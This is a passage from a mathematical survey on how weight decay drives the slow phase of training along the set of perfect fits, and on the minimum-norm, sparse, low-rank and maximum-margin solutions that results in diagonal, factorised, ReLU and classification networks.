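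Boursier and colleagues justify excluding saddle points by citing earlier proofs that gradient descent avoids them from almost every initialization. The assumptions don't require the loss on the set to be zero, so the theorem would also apply to a network stuck on a manifold of poor local minima, where weight decay would reduce the norm while the loss stayed constant and positive.

Many sets of minima are smooth at most points but not at others, called singular points. The theorem still describes the slow flow while it stays away from singular points. It does not cover a flow that ends at one, which can happen in problems such as matrix completion because the singular points may have the smallest norm.

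### Where the path ends

For each fixed λ, the weights converge to a point w where ∇F(w) = −λw. The gradient there is of order λ, so, by the curvature assumption, w lies within a distance of order λ of some point q on the set of minima. Because w is close to q, ∇F(w) is approximately H(w − q), where H is the Hessian at q. So −λw is approximately H(w − q), and in the limit w has the form Hv for some v. Such a vector has no component in the null space of H, so P(w)w = 0. Therefore, as λ tends to zero, these points can accumulate only at stationary points of the constrained problem.

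A stationary point could be a saddle of the norm, or even a maximum. It also need not be the point that the slow flow reaches. The convergence to the slow flow holds over any fixed interval of τ, but small errors could accumulate over infinite time and carry the weights elsewhere.

Boursier and colleagues rule this out when the slow flow converges to a strict local minimum w\* of the norm on the set, meaning that every other nearby point of the set has a larger norm. Then the penalised loss on a small sphere around w\* is higher than at w\* by at least a fixed multiple of λ. The weights enter the sphere because they follow the slow flow closely. Within a further time of order ln(1/λ), the loss drives them so close to the set that their penalised loss is below its value anywhere on the sphere. Since the penalised loss never increases, the weights can't leave. The resting point therefore tends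 to w\* as λ tends to zero.

The two-weight network meets this condition. For λ < 1 the weights converge to (√(1 − λ), √(1 − λ)), which tends to (1, 1) as λ → 0.

The strict-minimum condition fails for any network that multiplies two weight matrices U and V with an inner dimension of two or more. Examples are matrix completion with two factors and the attention layers of transformers, where a query matrix multiplies a key matrix. Replacing U by UQ and V by QᵀV, where Q is a rotation, changes neither the product UV nor the norm. Every perfect fit with non-zero U or V therefore belongs to a continuous family of perfect fits with equal norm, so none of them can be a strict minimum. All members of such a family compute the same function, so the predictions may well converge anyway, but proving this would take an additional argument.

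Even when the exact limit holds, w\* is only a local minimum, as in the example of the shifted parabola. Training from two random starts can therefore reach perfect fits with different norms, and weight decay will not remove the difference however long training continues.

The theorem also makes no assumptions about where the data come from, so it implies nothing about the test error. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) write that a full theory of grokking would have to prove that the network fits the data early, then generalises poorly for a long time before its test error finally improves. They credit Xu and colleagues with such a proof for linear regression with an ordinary squared-norm penalty. The theorem of Boursier and colleagues covers only the movement from the early fit to the final one.

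### The direction of the loss gradient near the zero-loss set

Musat reached a similar result at about the same time by comparing the directions of the two forces. The argument begins after the fast phase, when the weights already fit the training data perfectly.

The weights stay near the zero-loss set because the penalised loss never increases. At the start of the slow phase the training loss is zero, so the penalised loss is (λ/2)‖w(0)‖². From then on the training loss is at most (λ/2)‖w(0)‖², and the norm never exceeds its starting value. The points that are at least ε away from the zero-loss set and have norm at most ‖w(0)‖ form a closed and bounded region. This region contains no perfect fit, so the training loss has a positive minimum on it. If λ is small enough that (λ/2)‖w(0)‖² is below this minimum, the weights can never enter the region. Musat concludes that for every ε there is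 a λ small enough to keep the weights within ε of the zero-loss set forever.

Near the set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to every tangent direction. Let r be the distance from w to the nearest perfect fit q. The gradient at w is H(w − q) plus an error of order r². Every tangent direction v satisfies Hv = 0, so the first term has no component along v, and the gradient's component along v is at most of order r². If the Jacobian has full rank, the length of the whole gradient is of order r. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any tangent direction is therefore at most a constant times r.

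Musat illustrates this with the loss (w₂ − w₁²)², which is zero along a parabola. At a distance of 0.1 from the point (1, 1), measured perpendicular to the curve on its inner side, the gradient has length 0.90 and its component along the tangent is 0.034. At a distance of 0.01, these values are 0.099 and 0.00036. Reducing the distance by a factor of ten therefore reduces the gradient by a factor of about ten and its tangential component by a factor of about a hundred.

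### How far from the set the weights are

Musat infers from this that the loss causes no movement along the set and that weight decay alone drives learning. But weight decay is also weak, with a tangential pull of λ‖P(w)w‖, so the loss can be ignored only if the loss's tangential pull is much smaller than λ.

The bound on the training loss is not enough to show this. A loss of at most (λ/2)‖w(0)‖² with curvature μ allows a distance r of up to about √(λ/μ)‖w(0)‖. The tangential part of the loss gradient is of order r², so at a distance of order √λ it would be of order λ, the same as weight decay, and could change the path substantially.

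The actual distance is much smaller. The loss pulls the weights back toward the set at a speed of about μr or more, and weight decay pushes them off it at a speed of at most λR, where R is again a bound on the norm. So, for weights that are already near the set,

dr/dt ≤ −μr + λR,

up to corrections that are small when r is small. Weights that start on the set can never get farther from it than about λR/μ, since at that distance the pull back would win. Weights that start a little way off get within this range after a time of order ln(1/λ)/μ. This agrees with Fenichel's theorem, a standard result about systems with fast and slow motion. As *A Geometric Theory of Cognition for Machine Intelligence* (2025) states it, a perturbation of size ε leaves an attracting surface within a distance of order ε from the original one.

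When the weights are at a distance of order λ from the zero-loss set, the part of the loss gradient that points along the set is of order λ², while the weight decay term is of order λ. The slow phase lasts a time of order 1/λ, so weight decay can move the weights by an amount that does not depend on λ, while the loss moves them along the set by an amount of order λ. This completes the argument that the path is steepest descent on the norm.

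In the two-weight network with λ = 0.001, the slow phase starts near (2.06, 0.49), about 0.0002 from the hyperbola. There, weight decay pulls the weights along the hyperbola with a strength of about 0.0019, while the loss pulls them along it with a strength of about 0.00000008. Near the end of the slow phase, ‖P(w)w‖ becomes small and the two pulls can be comparable, but by then the weights are within a distance of order λ of their destination.

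Boursier and colleagues don't need this estimate. DΦ·∇F is exactly zero both on and off the set, so the loss contributes nothing to the motion of Φ(w) at any distance from the set. The distance only has to tend to zero, however slowly. The advantage of Musat's version is that it shows the balance of forces and gives quantities that one can measure in a real network.

### What "almost every dataset" covers

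The angle bound requires a region without singular points, which are perfect fits where the rows of the Jacobian are linearly dependent. Musat uses Sard's theorem, as Cooper did, to show that almost every dataset has no singular points. With the training inputs fixed, the targets that lead to singular fits have zero volume in the space of possible targets.

The norm never exceeds its initial value in the slow phase, so the weights stay in a bounded region. If the Jacobian has full rank at every perfect fit in that region, the perfect fits there form a smooth manifold, and the curvature perpendicular to it has a positive lower bound. These properties are most of what Boursier and colleagues assume about the set of minima.

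Sard's theorem requires the network to have d − km + 1 continuous derivatives. A network with 300 weights and ten training equations, like the one Boursier and colleagues use, needs 291. Networks built from smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent have infinitely many, but the ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z) and is the most common choice in experiments on this subject, has no derivative at z = 0.

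The larger difficulty is that the theorem covers only "almost every" choice of targets from a continuous range, while the targets in grokking experiments are usually discrete. In modular addition, the target for each example is a list of zeros with a single one at the position of the right answer. A given set of inputs has only finitely many such targets, and any finite set has zero volume. The theorem would therefore remain true even if every modular addition problem had singular fits.

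The simple solutions that we hope weight decay will find may be singular. In a network whose last layer is linear, the Jacobian has full rank whenever the hidden activations for the different training examples are linearly independent, so a fit can be singular only if those activations are dependent. They are dependent when the network handles many examples with a few shared features, as it does in these simple solutions. Dependent activations do not always make a fit singular, because the earlier layers can make up the missing rank, so each case has to be checked separately.

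We could make the dataset regular with probability one by adding a tiny random number to every target, but a nearby singularity would still affect training. In the network f = w₁w₂x with x = 1 and y = 0.001, the curvature perpendicular to the hyperbola of perfect fits is as low as 0.002 near the origin. For positive λ below 0.001, training comes to rest at an output of 0.001 − λ. At λ = 0.0001 the output is 10% too small, and at λ = 0.001 or more both weights decay to zero, so the output does too. The theorem is true for this dataset, but it describes training only when λ is far below 0.001.

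We also cannot ignore singular points just because they are rare in parameter space. The set of perfect fits has zero volume there too, and training still goes to it.

### Earlier versions in probability and dynamical systems

The mathematics behind the slow phase predates the interest in grokking. Katzenberger (1991) developed it for random processes in *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential Equation Forced Onto a Manifold*. He considered a process with noise and a very strong drift that, on its own, would carry the process to a stable manifold of fixed points. He proved that as the drift becomes infinitely strong, the process moves to the manifold immediately and stays there, and he derived an equation for its remaining motion. *Affine constraints in non-reversible diffusions with degenerate noise* (2025) restates the result for a process with an ordinary drift plus a second drift multiplied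 by 1/ε. If we take −w as the ordinary drift, −∇F(w) as the second drift and λ as ε, and remove the noise, we get exactly the equation for gradient flow in rescaled time.

*Reduced dynamics of stochastically perturbed gradient flows* (Fatkullin, Kovacic and Vanden-Eijnden, 2010) treats the case where the strong drift is the gradient of an energy whose minima form a surface, and gives explicit equations for the motion on that surface. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their result on the slow phase follows from this paper once the junction between the phases is handled. They give a separate proof because Katzenberger's methods are heavy and their own proof needs weaker assumptions. For the case without noise, *Phase reduction in the noise induced escape problem* (Poquet, 2013) also starts from the fact that a gradient flow with a stable curve of stationary points keeps an attracting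 curve after a small perturbation.

Parsons and Rogers (2015), in *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold*, turned Katzenberger's theorem into practical formulas, mainly for biology. In their examples from chemistry and population genetics, a quantity such as total population size settles quickly, while the population's composition drifts slowly. They too use a map from each point to the end of its fast path. They note that other researchers had often overlooked Katzenberger's work and rediscovered special cases of it. Noise adds a drift term to the slow equation, which comes from the curvature of the manifold and of the paths leading to it. Li and colleagues use this term to explain how training with noisy labels moves the parameters along the zero-loss set.

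Parsons and Rogers allow any small drift h(w), not just weight decay, and the slow motion is then P(w)h(w). The penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², for example, pulls the weights toward their starting values, so by this formula the slow motion would be steepest descent on the distance from the start. In a linear model, the fast phase already ends at the perfect fit closest to the start, so this penalty would cause no slow phase. In a network with a curved zero-loss set, it would generally cause some movement. Power and colleagues found decay toward the starting weights nearly as helpful as ordinary weight decay, and neither theorem explains why.

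The matrix P also depends on how training descends the loss. For a general fast motion, P leaves tangent directions unchanged, but the directions it sends to zero need not be perpendicular to them. They are perpendicular here because the fast motion is ordinary gradient flow, whose matrix of derivatives on the set is the symmetric matrix −H. If the optimiser instead multiplies the loss gradient, but not the weight decay, by a fixed positive diagonal matrix A, each weight has its own learning rate. The zero-loss set is the same, but the slow phase then lowers the weighted sum of squares wᵀA⁻¹w, and the weights generally settle at a different perfect fit.

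## What the smallest norm means in particular networks

The slow phase lowers the norm of the parameters, but predictions depend only on the function the parameters compute. How a smaller norm changes that function depends on how the network combines its weights.

### Movement that no prediction reveals

In the network f = w₁w₂x, the difference D = w₁² − w₂² shrinks as exp(−2λt) under weight decay. Because (w₁² + w₂²)² = D² + 4(w₁w₂)², the squared norm on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 is

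w₁² + w₂² = √(D² + 4).

If the weights reach the hyperbola at (3, 1/3), their squared norm falls from 9.11 to about 2.33 by τ = λt = 1 and tends to 2, while the network computes f(x) = x throughout.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, traced quantities like D, which stay constant without weight decay, to symmetries of the network. Suppose we can multiply one group of weights A by any positive number c and divide another group B by c without changing the loss. Then the loss is constant along the direction (A, −B), so its gradient is perpendicular to that direction:

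⟨A, ∇L_A⟩ = ⟨B, ∇L_B⟩

The loss does not affect the rate of change of ‖A‖² − ‖B‖², and weight decay shrinks this difference as exp(−2λt), whatever the data.

Because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for positive c, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow without weight decay conserves, for every hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. *Transformative or Conservative?*, a 2025 paper on conservation laws for ResNets and Transformers, found similar conserved quantities in attention layers and noted that with weight decay they are zero at the optimum.

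With a finite learning rate η, each step also adds η²(‖∇L_A‖² − ‖∇L_B‖²) to the difference between the squared norms of layers A and B. Kunin and colleagues included this term in their formula and compared its predictions with the training of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, at a learning rate of 0.1. The predicted and measured differences between neighbouring layers matched almost perfectly. The term should matter little in the slow phase, because the loss gradient is then only of order λ.

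Balancing also shows which part of the norm does affect the function. If a hidden unit has incoming weights of length r and a single outgoing weight a, then

a² + r² = (|a| − r)² + 2|a|r.

For a ReLU unit, half the sum of the squared input and output weights equals half the squared difference between the norms of the two sets of weights, plus the product of those norms. Rescaling the weights can remove the first term without changing the function, while the product depends only on the size of the unit's contribution. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) concludes that weight decay on a two-layer ReLU network is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of these products over all units. Because this penalty adds sizes rather than squares, it favours solutions in which many units contribute nothing.

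### Diagonal linear networks and sparsity

The simplest example is the diagonal linear network, f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢwᵢxᵢ, which is a linear model whose coefficients βᵢ = uᵢwᵢ are products of two weights. For a given βᵢ, the smallest possible uᵢ² + wᵢ² is 2|βᵢ|, so the smallest possible penalty (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖w‖²) for given coefficients is λΣ|βᵢ|. This is λ times the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, and least squares with this penalty is called the lasso. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) uses this equivalence to apply results about sparse estimation to neural networks.

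Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2), y = 2, so the perfect fits satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. An ordinary linear model with weight decay tends to the fit with the smallest sum of squares, (0.4, 0.8). The diagonal network's minimum-norm solution is (0, 1), which gives the first input zero weight.

The difference comes from how much each penalty increases for a small coefficient. Under a squared penalty, raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 adds only 0.0001, so there is rarely a reason for it to be exactly zero. The ℓ1 penalty grows in proportion to the absolute value of β, so a coefficient stays at zero unless making it nonzero lowers the total absolute value of the others by more than its own.

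The same preference for a small ℓ1 norm can be useless on a different task. With Musat's example 1 + 1 = 2, every fit with non-negative coefficients has β₁ + β₂ = 2, so they all have the same ℓ1 norm. Suppose the diagonal network starts with u₁ = w₁ and u₂ = w₂, all positive. Training with weight decay then scales both coefficients by the same factor at every moment, so their ratio never changes. A network that starts at β = (0.1, 0.3) ends near (0.5, 1.5) and computes 3 + 5 as 9. The ordinary linear model learns addition from the same example with the same weight decay.

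### Matrix factorisation and low rank

In matrix factorisation the model is a matrix M = UVᵀ, and the training data are some of its entries. Here the smallest norm leads to the nuclear norm ‖M‖₊, the sum of the singular values of M. Write the singular value decomposition as M = ASBᵀ, where S is diagonal and holds the singular values, and A and B have orthonormal columns. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) gives a short proof:

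‖M‖₊ = tr(AᵀUVᵀB) ≤ ‖AᵀU‖·‖BᵀV‖ ≤ ‖U‖·‖V‖ ≤ ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Setting U = A√S and V = B√S turns all the inequalities into equalities, so the minimum of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all factorisations of M is ‖M‖₊. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) derives the same identity and attributes the mechanism in all these cases to the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

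Penalising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, tends to make many of them zero, for the same reason that the ℓ1 norm makes coefficients zero. A matrix with few non-zero singular values has low rank. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 1) and second row (1, z), where z is the missing entry. The squared nuclear norm of a 2 × 2 matrix is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. In this example it equals (z − 1)² + 4 when z is at most 1, and (z + 1)² when z is larger. It is smallest at z = 1, where the matrix has rank one. Minimising the sum of squared entries instead would give z = 0.

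Minimizing the nuclear norm favors low rank but does not guarantee it. If we change the top-left entry to 0.5, the only rank-one completion has z = 2, but the nuclear norm is smallest at z = 0.5, where the rank is two. If the true matrix had rank one, weight decay would fill in the wrong value.

The imbalance between the factors is now a matrix, UᵀU − VᵀV, which also shrinks as exp(−2λt). Once it is zero, the factors have the smallest norm of any that produce M. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same for tensor networks, which multiply arrays along the edges of a graph, provided the graph is a tree. On graphs with loops, the imbalance still decays, but balanced weights need not have the smallest norm.

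More factors strengthen the preference. The least sum of squares of L numbers whose product is s is L·s^(2/L). Correspondingly, as *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) explains, weight decay on a product of L matrices penalises the sum of the singular values raised to the power 2/L. We can compare two matrices whose singular values both add up to 8:

| Number of factors | Cost of one singular value of 8 | Cost of two singular values of 4 |
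|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.1 |

With three or more factors this penalty is no longer convex, so a network can converge to a poor local minimum that would not exist with two factors. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) shows that weight decay also equalises the layers: at a stationary point of the penalised loss, all the weight matrices have the same norm.

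### Two-layer ReLU networks and changes of slope

A two-layer ReLU network with one input computes f(x) = Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖx + bₖ). Each unit adds a kink at x = −bₖ/wₖ, where the slope changes by aₖ|wₖ|. If weight decay does not apply to the biases bₖ, the smallest possible half squared norm for a unit that computes the same function is |aₖwₖ|, which is the size of its change of slope.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, turned this into an exact formula for networks of unlimited width. The smallest half squared norm that represents f is

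max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

For a function with kinks, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes of slope. The cost can't be lower than either term. The absolute changes of slope add up to at most Σ|aₖwₖ|. The slopes at the two ends add up to Σaₖwₖ, because each unit is active at only one end, so their sum can't exceed Σ|aₖwₖ| either. The harder half of the proof shows that some network's cost equals the larger term. A straight line has no change of slope, so its cost comes from the second term and is twice its slope.

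Joining the training points with straight lines always minimises this cost, but other functions often reach the same minimum. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Joining them gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, with kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2. The function 2·max(0, x − 1.5) also passes through all four points, with a single kink of size 2. Both functions have a cost of 2. Savarese and colleagues found that networks with 20 and 100 units fitted the same ten points with visibly different functions of equal cost.

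A penalty on the biases breaks the tie. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that the cost then becomes

∫√(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx,

if the network may also add a straight line at no cost. The extra factor appears because the incoming weights now have length √(wₖ² + bₖ²), which is |wₖ| times √(1 + x²) at the position of the kink. In the example, joining the points now costs √2 + √5 ≈ 3.650, while the single kink costs 2√3.25 ≈ 3.606 and is the unique minimum.

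This happens in general because √(1 + x²) curves upward, so merging two kinks of the same sign into one at their average position lowers the norm. Boursier and Flammarion proved that a least-norm fit to n points has at most n − 1 kinks, whereas without the bias penalty some least-norm fits have infinitely many. They note the common belief that penalizing the biases makes little difference, and suggest that the two versions look alike in practice because gradient methods treat biases and other weights the same way.

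Penalizing the biases makes the cost depend on where the data lie. If we move all four points ten units to the right, the two functions have costs of 23.0870 and 23.0868. The gap shrinks from about 0.045 to less than 0.0002, so weight decay favors merging the kinks much less strongly.

For networks with several inputs, *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) replaces the second derivative with the Radon transform of a power of the Laplacian, which measures how sharply the function bends across each hyperplane.

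### Why the simple solutions are singular points

The two-phase theorem often does not apply at these sparse and low-rank solutions. Boursier and colleagues prove that in diagonal networks and in matrix factorisation with wide factors, the stationary points form a smooth manifold once we remove weight vectors with a zero coordinate, or weight matrices that are not invertible. The removed points include the sparse and low-rank solutions.

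We can find out whether a particular solution is singular by counting. At a perfect fit, the Jacobian needs one independent row for every training equation. In a diagonal network, a pair with uᵢ = wᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the Jacobian, so a solution with s non-zero coefficients has a Jacobian of rank at most s. For an n × m matrix of rank ρ whose factors have the smallest norm, the limit is ρ(n + m − ρ). In a ReLU network with one input, units whose incoming weights point in the same direction together contribute at most 2. Boursier and colleagues ran simulations on one problem of each kind, and in all three the target is singular:

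| Network | Target | Training equations | Largest possible rank of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | 3 non-zero coefficients | 12 | 3 |
| Matrix factorisation, 20 × 20 | rank 3 | 200 | 111 |
| Two-layer ReLU, one input | 3 units | 10 | 6 |

The last column of the table also gives an upper bound on how many numbers we need to describe a solution of that kind. When the data give more equations than that, they can single out the simple solution among all equally simple ones, so we can reasonably hope that training will recover it. These extra equations also make the solution singular.

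As the weights approach a singular point, the curvature that holds them on the zero-loss set falls toward zero in some directions, so the two phases are no longer separate. Boursier and colleagues leave convergence to singular points as an open problem.

For the end point alone, there is a way around the difficulty in the first two networks. Keep λ fixed and look at where gradient flow can come to rest. In a diagonal network, let gᵢ be the derivative of the training loss with respect to βᵢ. At a resting point,

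gᵢwᵢ = −λuᵢ and gᵢuᵢ = −λwᵢ.

If the pair (uᵢ, wᵢ) is not zero, these equations imply that |gᵢ| = λ and that βᵢ has the opposite sign to gᵢ. If the pair is zero and |gᵢ| is greater than λ, giving both weights a small size ε with suitable signs lowers the penalised loss by (|gᵢ| − λ)ε² to leading order. Such a point is a saddle of a kind that gradient flow avoids from almost every start. At all other resting points, |gᵢ| is at most λ wherever βᵢ = 0. This and the first condition are exactly the conditions for a global minimum of the lasso.

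So for any fixed λ, almost every starting point leads to a global minimum of the penalised loss. This minimum has norm at most R, the norm of the smallest perfect fit, and training loss at most (λ/2)R². As λ tends to zero, the minimum therefore tends to a minimum-norm solution, singular or not. The same argument works for matrix factorisation if U and V have more columns than the smaller dimension of M, because some direction is then unused in both factors and can serve as the zero pair.

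In these two networks, the third claim holds for almost every starting point if we train to convergence before letting λ tend to zero. The argument does not show what path the weights take or how long they may stay near a saddle. It also relies on the penalised problem being convex in β or M, so it does not extend to products of three or more matrices.

### Networks with kinks

The theorems of Boursier and colleagues and of Musat do not cover ReLU networks. As long as no unit switches on or off for any training input, the training loss is a polynomial in the weights and the earlier reasoning applies. When a unit switches, the loss gradient jumps by an amount proportional to the training error. In the slow phase that error is of order λ, so the jump can be as large as the weight-decay term in the gradient, and the path along the zero-loss set can change direction abruptly.

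These corners matter because the minimum-norm solution can lie on one. If we drop the point (3, 3) from the earlier example, the smallest-norm fit to the other three points when biases are penalised is max(0, x − 1). Its kink is at the training input x = 1, where the loss has no derivative.

*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the slow phase of a two-layer ReLU network. It treats each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias as a single vector. Weight decay shrinks this vector without changing its direction, so only the training error can turn it.

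This does not contradict the conclusion that weight decay drives the slow phase. After the fast phase, weight decay maintains a small training error, approximately

e ≈ −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K is JJᵀ divided by the number of examples. This error exerts the force that keeps the weights near the zero-loss set, and the same force turns the units. As the weights shrink, K shrinks too, so the error grows and turns the units more strongly. Xu, Lin and colleagues prove that, for a given error, the directions that attract units are isolated and finite in number. Units near the same attracting direction then converge on each other exponentially fast, and a wide network comes to behave like a much narrower one.

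In the main experiment, a network with 200 units fitted four training points within about 450 epochs. The lengths levelled off near epoch 16,000, but the directions were still converging long after that. The function therefore kept getting simpler after the norm had almost stopped changing, the reverse of what happens on the hyperbola.

Units that are inactive on every training input get no gradient from the loss, so their directions stay fixed and their contributions to the output shrink as exp(−2λt). If the network's input is one-dimensional, such a unit can affect predictions only outside the range of the training data.

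These results are only partial. The convergence theorems assume that no unit crosses a training input during the last stage, which excludes the corners. They also assume that every surviving unit is exactly balanced, although the imbalance only decays toward zero. Xu, Lin and colleagues do not prove that the final directions match those of the target function, and in runs with other targets the network ended with more directions than the target has.

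## Classification, where the loss never quite reaches zero

Most networks that sort inputs into classes train on the cross-entropy loss or its two-class version, the logistic loss. Suppose the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the output f(w, x) gives the predicted class. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + exp(−y f(w, x))). The product y f(w, x) is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. A larger margin always gives a smaller loss, but no finite margin gives a loss of zero. (On a real computer, rounding can still turn the computed loss into zero in long runs.)

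A network that classifies every training example correctly can therefore always lower its loss by making its outputs larger. There is no set of zero-loss weights to move along, so neither theorem about the slow phase applies. Musat lists cross-entropy as a limitation, and Boursier and colleagues write that in classification the manifold lies "at infinity".

Let a model have a single weight w and loss exp(−w), which theorists often use because it behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. Without weight decay, a weight that starts at zero reaches log(1 + t) at training time t and grows forever. With weight decay, the total loss is exp(−w) + (λ/2)w², and the weight stops where exp(−w) = λw. This gives w ≈ 5.25 for λ = 0.001 and w ≈ 11.4 for λ = 0.000001. Taking logarithms gives w = log(1/λ) − log w, so the stopping point grows without bound, roughly like log(1/λ), as λ tends to zero.

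In classification, whether the norm falls depends on where the weights start. At λ = 0.001, a weight that starts at 10 shrinks to 5.25, while one that starts at zero classifies its example correctly almost at once and then grows to 5.25.

### The smallest norm with a margin of one

The weights do not converge, but their direction w/‖w‖ can. For many networks, the predicted class depends only on this direction. A network is homogeneous of order p if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵖ. A linear classifier has order 1, and a ReLU network with p layers and no biases has order p.

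To compare directions fairly, we divide the smallest margin on the training set by ‖w‖ᵖ, which gives the normalised margin γ. If we then rescale the weights so that the smallest margin is exactly 1, their norm becomes γ^(−1/p). Maximising the normalised margin is therefore the same problem as

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(w, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same equivalence for non-Euclidean norms. The constraints in classification are inequalities, rather than the equations f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ used in regression.

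A stationary point of this problem satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions: w is a combination of the gradients of the margins, with no negative coefficients, and only examples whose margin is exactly 1 have positive coefficients. We can see why weight decay leads there by writing qᵢ for the margin of example i and looking at a resting point of the penalised exponential loss, where

λw = Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ(w).

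The coefficients exp(−qᵢ) are all positive. At a resting point that classifies every example correctly, the margins and the gaps between them grow as λ shrinks, so the examples with the smallest margins come to account for almost the whole sum.

The conclusion is stronger for the global minimum of the penalised loss. Rosset and colleagues proved in 2004 that, for linear classifiers, the direction of the weights at this minimum tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ tends to zero. Wei and colleagues extended this to homogeneous networks in 2019. Neither result shows that training finds the global minimum.

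### From linear classifiers to networks

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier finds the maximum-margin direction without any weight decay, provided that some linear classifier gets every example right. The weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The same holds for cross-entropy with several classes, where the margin is the lead of the right class over each of the others.

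Unlike in linear regression, the starting point doesn't affect the direction the weights converge to, but its influence fades very slowly. Take the single input (1, 1) with label +1, and start at (−1, 1) as in Musat's addition example. Under the exponential loss, the difference between the two weights stays at 2, while their sum grows as log(1 + 2t). The weights reach (2.8, 4.8) at t = 1,000 and (6.3, 8.3) at t = 1,000,000. They approach the direction (1, 1) only because the difference becomes small relative to the sum. In general, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. Weight decay with λ = 0.001 shrinks the difference itself as exp(−λt), and the weights settle at (2.9, 2.9).

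Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5, while the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The held-out loss more than doubled, because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. Most of the drop in error came by epoch 400, when the error was 9.1% and the network still misclassified a few training images, so the run gives little evidence about improvement after a perfect fit.

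Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks under gradient flow. Once the loss L = Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ) falls below 1, every example is classified correctly. From then on, they track a smoothed version of the normalised margin, log(1/L)/‖w‖ᵖ, which differs from the exact normalised margin by at most log k/‖w‖ᵖ for k examples.

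The smoothed margin never decreases. Let g = −∇L be the velocity of the weights. Homogeneity gives wᵀ∇qᵢ = p qᵢ, and every qᵢ is at least log(1/L), so gᵀw ≥ p L log(1/L). The logarithm of the smoothed margin therefore changes at the rate

‖g‖²/(L log(1/L)) − p gᵀw/‖w‖² ≥ (p/gᵀw) · (‖g‖² − (gᵀw)²/‖w‖²).

The last bracket is the squared length of the part of g perpendicular to w, so it can't be negative. The margin rises whenever the gradient changes the direction of the weights.

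Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the weights' direction is a stationary point of the smallest-norm problem. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever without converging. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out in 2020 for tame networks, which include nearly all networks in use. That year, Chizat and Bach reached an analogous result for two-layer networks of infinite width.

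Many networks are not homogeneous, because they have biases, smooth activation functions or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that become homogeneous as the weights grow. It keeps only the part of the output that dominates at large weights, f_H(w, x) = lim f(rw, x)/rᵖ as r → ∞, and proves that the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the smallest-norm problem for f_H. The training loss must first fall below a threshold that depends on the size of the neglected terms. The theorem does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention.

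Deep networks may take a very long time to get near the limit. An 18-layer ResNet without batch normalisation has order 18, and its norm grows like (log t)^(1/18). Going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 doubles log t, which raises the norm by about 4%. The neglected terms shrink relative to the main one only about as fast as the norm grows, so their relative size would hardly change.

With squared loss instead of cross-entropy, finite weights can usually fit the data perfectly, but not always. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, study a simplified attention model that must find one matching item in a list and copy the item after it. With high probability over the data, no finite weights minimise its squared loss. In their experiments, the weights grew while their direction approached the maximum-margin separator. They prove this for runs whose loss tends to zero,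 under further conditions on the training path.

### Large starting weights and small weight decay

The results so far describe the final direction, but not why a network might first spend a long time at a different solution. Lyu and colleagues address this for homogeneous, twice-differentiable networks, in both classification and regression. The weights start at αw̄, where α is large and w̄ is a fixed vector that makes the network output zero for every input. The strength λ shrinks as a power of 1/α.

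For a long time, weight decay shrinks the weights almost without turning them, so w ≈ s w̄ with s = α exp(−λt). Homogeneity and a first-order expansion then give

f(w, x) ≈ sᵖ ∇f(w̄, x)ᵀ(w/s − w̄).

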